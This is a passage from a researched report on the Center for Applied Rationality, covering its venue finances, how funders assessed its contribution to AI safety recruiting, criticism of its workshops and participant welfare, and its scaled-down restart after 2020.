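CFAR ran fewer programs in the house after 2020 and attracted few outside bookings, and the building became a significant net expense. MIRI's *AI Risk for Computer Scientists* notes that by 2023 MIRI was not actively planning more of those workshops. CFAR now rents the house to other groups. The house has 12 bedrooms, 50 beds and a classroom for 40, according to CFAR's *Bodega Bay Venue Rental Information*.

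At the end of 2025, CFAR still owned the building and was paying the mortgage. It expected the building to cost about $285,000 in 2026, including utilities, taxes, repairs and caretaking. That is more than twice the $120,000 a year it had forecast in 2017 for the mortgage and maintenance, though the later figure covers more items and reflects eight years of rising prices. CFAR hoped to recover about $200,000 from outside bookings and to save perhaps $35,000 to $65,000 by holding its own programs there, leaving a net cost of roughly $20,000 to $50,000. It did not want to sell, but said it could "in extremity," and that the proceeds would cover a few years of its much reduced budget.

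## How has CFAR's value to AI safety been judged since?

Funders who examined CFAR mostly agreed that it had brought people into AI safety. They were less sure that it was well run or that it would keep bringing people in. Open Philanthropy and the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) were deciding whether to fund CFAR themselves, so they assessed it as a whole. There is no known assessment of what BERI's money in particular achieved.

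### Open Philanthropy, 2016 to 2020

Open Philanthropy criticized CFAR when it made its first general grant to the organization, $1,035,000 over two years. Its *Center for Applied Rationality General Support* (2016) rates CFAR's management and operations below the funder's usual standard and finds only limited improvement over two years. A possible exception was the 2015 summer program for MIRI, which seemed to have succeeded in recruiting researchers. About $720,000 of the grant was for fixing the organization's problems through higher salaries, new hires and outsourced accounting.

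Open Philanthropy made its grant because CFAR shared its goals, had already drawn some talented people toward work on AI risk, and couldn't easily fix its weaknesses without funds. But it became less confident about the value of CFAR's recruiting. When it decided on the grant, it guessed that extra researchers might be quite valuable to MIRI. It substantially lowered that estimate after completing an evaluation of MIRI, though it remained very uncertain. It also worried that CFAR might mainly attract people with no background in machine learning.

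In January 2018, the month of BERI's venue grant, Open Philanthropy found that CFAR had largely met its targets for organizational improvement and renewed its support. It was mainly interested in workshops that led able people to more useful careers by introducing them to effective altruism or strengthening their ties to it. Open Philanthropy (2018) planned to judge the new grant mainly by whether CFAR provided "adequate evidence" of such changes.

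Open Philanthropy made its last general grant to CFAR, $375,000, in February 2020. It called this an "exit grant", gave no reason for leaving, and published no verdict on the 2018 test with it. CFAR may have failed the test, or Open Philanthropy's priorities may have changed, and outsiders can't tell which. The pandemic was not the reason, because CFAR was already planning for the loss of this support in December 2019.

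Open Philanthropy described the $375,000 grant as about a year of operating support. CFAR expected to spend $115,000 a month in 2020, so the grant would have covered little more than three months of its whole budget. Open Philanthropy may have meant a year of its own contribution, reduced from the usual $500,000 or so. It kept some ties to CFAR, giving $700,000 in 2022 for SPARC, the separately managed summer camp.

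### The Long-Term Future Fund's argument in 2019

By early 2019 CFAR was short of money, partly because its volunteer council for handling disputes among alumni had dealt badly with complaints about a community member, Brent Dill. CFAR disbanded the council in September 2018. Timothy Telleen-Lawton, who had succeeded Pete Michaud as executive director, apologized to the people involved. According to Timelines Wiki, he said any lack of resources or oversight was CFAR's fault, not the volunteers'. He published a postmortem in March 2019.

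CFAR skipped its winter fundraiser because it thought asking the community for money before working out what had gone wrong would be in poor taste. The previous winter's fundraiser had raised more than $750,000. Another at the end of 2019 raised $225,552.

The Long-Term Future Fund gave CFAR $150,000, the largest of 21 grants in a round totaling $875,150. Oliver Habryka, who wrote up the decision in the fund's *April 2019* (2019), thought CFAR had responded well to its mistakes. He disclosed that he worked on LessWrong, which technically made him a CFAR employee, and that he shared a building with CFAR's staff. He felt free to criticize the organization but slightly hesitant to speak harshly of individuals.

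Habryka believed that CFAR's introductory workshops had done a great deal of good, and he cared most about their effect on how people reason together. He wrote that the early arguments for taking AI risk seriously were hard to test by experiment, so they needed a group with the skills and habits to assess them in other ways, and that CFAR had helped form one. Double crux, for example, had spread through the community and improved how it evaluated ideas and projects. Habryka thought that such shared norms might account for most of the community's value. He also credited the workshops with making some people much better at their existing work on existential risk, and with giving passive supporters strong social ties to others in the field.

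In 2016, Anna Salamon had made a similar case for CFAR's new focus. Habryka was in a good position to see the effects he described, but he gave no measurements of them.

Habryka was much less confident about CFAR's future. Its founders and many other early staff had left or stepped back, and he expected organizations to get a lot worse when that happens. (He listed Salamon among those less involved, but became unsure after talking to her.) The remaining staff did not seem excited by the introductory workshops, and CFAR was struggling to attract top talent. Earlier instructors had cared strongly about finding the truth and had passed this on in conversation, even when their classes were about personal productivity. Habryka thought their successors cared less about it, so the benefit he valued most was likely to shrink.

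Habryka recommended the grant largely because CFAR might otherwise have had to let go of much of its staff, which would be hard to reverse. He also liked the workshops for programmers that CFAR ran with MIRI. He expected MIRI to pay for those anyway, but they needed CFAR's instructors. He meant the $150,000 to prevent drastic cuts until the next round, by which time he hoped to have a firmer opinion. The grant is therefore weak evidence that LTFF thought CFAR was worth its full budget, although the fund recommended the same amount again that August. Habryka didn't mention BERI's grants or the house in his argument.

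### The Survival and Flourishing Fund

Jaan Tallinn continued to support CFAR through the successor to BERI's grants program. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) lists these recommendations for CFAR itself:

| Round | Amount |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2019 | $110,000 |
| Fourth quarter of 2019 | $150,000 |
| Second half of 2020 | $254,000, from three sources |
| First half of 2021 | $1,207,000 |
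| Second half of 2022 | $450,000 |
| 2026 | $5,000 |

The total is $2,176,000, more than BERI awarded. It leaves out much larger sums for LessWrong and other projects that used CFAR as their legal recipient. The 2021 recommendation was the largest of its round, although CFAR had stopped its regular workshops the year before.

SFF gives no reason for any of these amounts beyond "general support." Its assessors change between rounds, and they may have settled on $5,000 because they thought CFAR had other money or that other applicants needed it more, so the small amount may not reflect a low opinion of CFAR. SFF's list of its support is also incomplete. CFAR reported receiving $150,000 from SFF in the second quarter of 2025, but SFF lists nothing for CFAR in that year's round.

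### What people in the field said had influenced them

The best outside evidence about CFAR's effect on careers comes from a survey that Open Philanthropy ran between September and November 2020, after its exit grant to CFAR. It invited 242 people, and 217 replied. Most were doing or considering longtermist work, meaning work to improve the long-run future. Open Philanthropy and its advisers had chosen most of them as people likely to do an unusual amount of good. Many worked on AI risk, but others worked on biosecurity or on building the effective altruism community, so the results do not describe AI safety researchers alone.

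Respondents first named, without a list to choose from, the four things that had most increased the good they expected to do. Fewer than 16 of the 217 named CFAR. It still came fourth among the people, organizations, writings and discussion groups that Open Philanthropy ranked, because the answers varied so much and so many were things like a supportive family.

Respondents also rated 34 specific influences. Taking all the measures together, Eli Rose, who wrote up the survey for Open Philanthropy, placed CFAR in a "second tier" with OpenAI and LessWrong. CFAR matched or beat leaders such as the careers charity 80,000 Hours on some measures and did worse on others. Its score came from both its mainline workshops and the programs it ran with MIRI. When a respondent named a joint program, the analysts gave half the credit to each organization, as Salamon had recommended.

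This is stronger evidence than CFAR's own 2017 figures because CFAR neither selected these respondents nor coded their answers, although it did advise on the survey's design. But as Rose warned, the survey is mostly about success stories and would have missed people whom a workshop drove away from the field. With some exceptions, groups and writings linked to the rationality community drew negative reactions more often than others, but Open Philanthropy did not publish a separate figure for CFAR. The rankings also don't account for cost, so they cannot show whether CFAR was a good use of money.

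The survey has little bearing on BERI's grants. Rose thought most of the effects it recorded happened between 2015 and 2018, and CFAR did not start using the house until mid-2018.

### Did the teaching work?

A career count does not measure whether CFAR made people think better, which was its stated reason for turning to AI safety. A workshop could lead someone to a job at MIRI by introducing them to the right people, whatever they learned in class. One critic, commenting on *CFAR update, and New CFAR workshops* (2025), thought networking had been the workshops' main benefit. Salamon later wrote that CFAR had designed its workshops to help people make friends, because close friendships and clear thinking can support each other.

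CFAR tried to measure changes in people who attended its workshops between February 2014 and April 2015, and published a study that included personality measures such as conscientiousness. Its 2017 impact report left these measures out. When someone asked about this in an online discussion, a CFAR researcher answered that the report was only about alumni's effect on the world. CFAR was still collecting the personality data but mostly analyzed it in large batches, because a single workshop had too few participants to show a clear result.

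The questioner had also suggested Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test of reasoning with visual patterns, partly because it measures performance and doesn't rely on self-reports. The researcher agreed this was an advantage, but thought the test measured fairly stable abilities and could miss a large improvement in practical problem-solving. The questioner replied that anxiety affected their own scores, and that CFAR's classes could plausibly reduce that anxiety.

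The researcher's objection is reasonable, but it leaves CFAR relying heavily on self-reports. In 2025 CFAR acknowledged that randomized trials had not verified most of what it taught. Salamon called the curriculum "fairly cool" but said it had never improved enough to give anyone superpowers.

### Recruiting and its effect on the workshops

In 2016 a donor warned that committing to one cause would distort CFAR's teaching, and nine years later Salamon described a related problem. She had been constantly afraid of AI risk and went to workshops partly to make progress on it, which left her too tired to take much interest in participants whose skills did not obviously help. Other leaders also judged people too narrowly, and she thought this narrowed the alumni community. She also thought that staff had claimed more authority than they deserved, and that many participants had come wanting CFAR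 to make them better effective altruists.

CFAR had a financial reason to continue in this way. Salamon wrote that most donations between 2012 and 2020 came from people concerned about AI, who gave because CFAR recruited for MIRI or because they thought it would help in some other way. Many participants were also willing to pay the $3,900 fee because they regarded the workshop as an effective altruism expense. BERI's grants fit this pattern, as far as their purpose is known.

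Salamon also admitted that when people publicly criticized CFAR's plans, she had seen withholding information as one way to keep them from doing so again. She feared that staff would lose morale if even a small minority said CFAR was doing things wrong. She did not say that anyone had falsified results, and CFAR had published many of the weaknesses in its 2017 figures. Still, her account is a good reason to give more weight to evidence from outside CFAR.

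In the 2025 comments, someone who had worked on AIRCS, the programmer workshops, described similar tensions. The workshops were openly part of MIRI's hiring process, yet about a quarter of the content was Circling, a group practice in which people discuss their feelings toward one another in the moment. Staff could spend days in deep personal conversation with a participant and then decide fairly quickly, in a meeting, not to select them. The commenter thought the team had handled this well overall and knew of no participant it had exploited or mistreated.

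### Complaints about participants' welfare

Duncan Sabien, who worked at CFAR from 2015 to 2019 and was its curriculum director for much of that time, was far more critical. In the same discussion, he said he would strongly discourage his friends and family from attending the new workshops. He wrote that some staff had agendas they often kept to themselves, and that participants' interests might come second, third or lower. He thought these issues had not been a problem for at least 95% of participants. He gave no specific incidents, saying there were limits on what he could share. Another commenter objected that the warning was too general for anyone to answer.

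Salamon denied that CFAR had neglected its duty of care. She said that when she hoped to recruit a participant for AI safety, she had generally told them so. She instead accepted that CFAR had made errors in how it shaped the group's beliefs. A commenter named Tsvi shared that concern and wrote that CFAR had helped many people but had also fairly often damaged their thinking, because newcomers had too little say in the story the group told about itself.

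Sabien and Salamon, who both worked closely with the staff in question, agree that other aims sometimes affected how staff treated participants, but disagree about whether this became a breach of duty. An outsider can't settle that disagreement without details.

Another commenter asked why rationality workshops would ever trigger psychosis, since they are meant to help people judge what is real. Salamon replied that of the roughly 1,800 people who had attended a CFAR event lasting at least four and a half days, she knew of two who had a full manic or psychotic episode during or soon after an event. Both had apparently had milder episodes before. In the later case, from around 2018, the person had taken cannabis that another participant supplied without the staff's knowledge. Salamon also knew of someone who had an episode after signing up but before attending.

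These numbers are not enough to establish whether the workshops raised the risk. They include only cases Salamon heard about, and she did not say how many people were in the comparison group or how long they had waited to attend. After the first case, CFAR tried to get better at spotting warning signs. It advised people with a history of mania or psychosis not to attend its new workshops, or at least to speak to a psychiatrist first.

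### CFAR since 2020

CFAR stopped its workshops during the pandemic and announced a sabbatical in June 2020. It tried offering coaching that year and ran four free workshops in the Czech Republic in autumn 2022, but was otherwise fairly quiet until 2025, when it announced two pilot workshops, one in California that November and one near Austin, Texas, in January 2026. It also asked people to call it "a" Center for Applied Rationality, because it did not want to appear to be the only one.

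Salamon, now executive director, says that CFAR no longer aims to recruit people for AI safety or to persuade them to support better AI policy. About two-thirds of the workshop material is from the old curriculum, and all the instructors work part-time. She is wary of donations from people looking for a proven way to turn money into measurable good. If the new approach cannot support itself, she plans to close CFAR rather than return to the old one.

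Most responses she heard to the restart were favorable. Lauren Lee, a former instructor who had written in a 2019 grant application that she believed most former employees left because of burnout, supported it. Several other former colleagues doubted that resuming was a good idea.

CFAR is now much smaller. At the end of 2025 it had about $129,000, enough for roughly four months. This implies spending of around $32,000 a month, compared with the $115,000 a month it had planned for 2020. The November pilot lost about $28,400, and CFAR expected to lose about $130,600 on four workshops in 2026. It hoped to raise between $125,000 and $200,000 but later reported that it had fallen short. By mid-2026 it had held the January workshop and scheduled only one more for the year, in the San Francisco Bay Area from September 30 to October 4, according to *Upcoming CFAR Workshop* (Davis_Kingsley and pregreene,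 2026).
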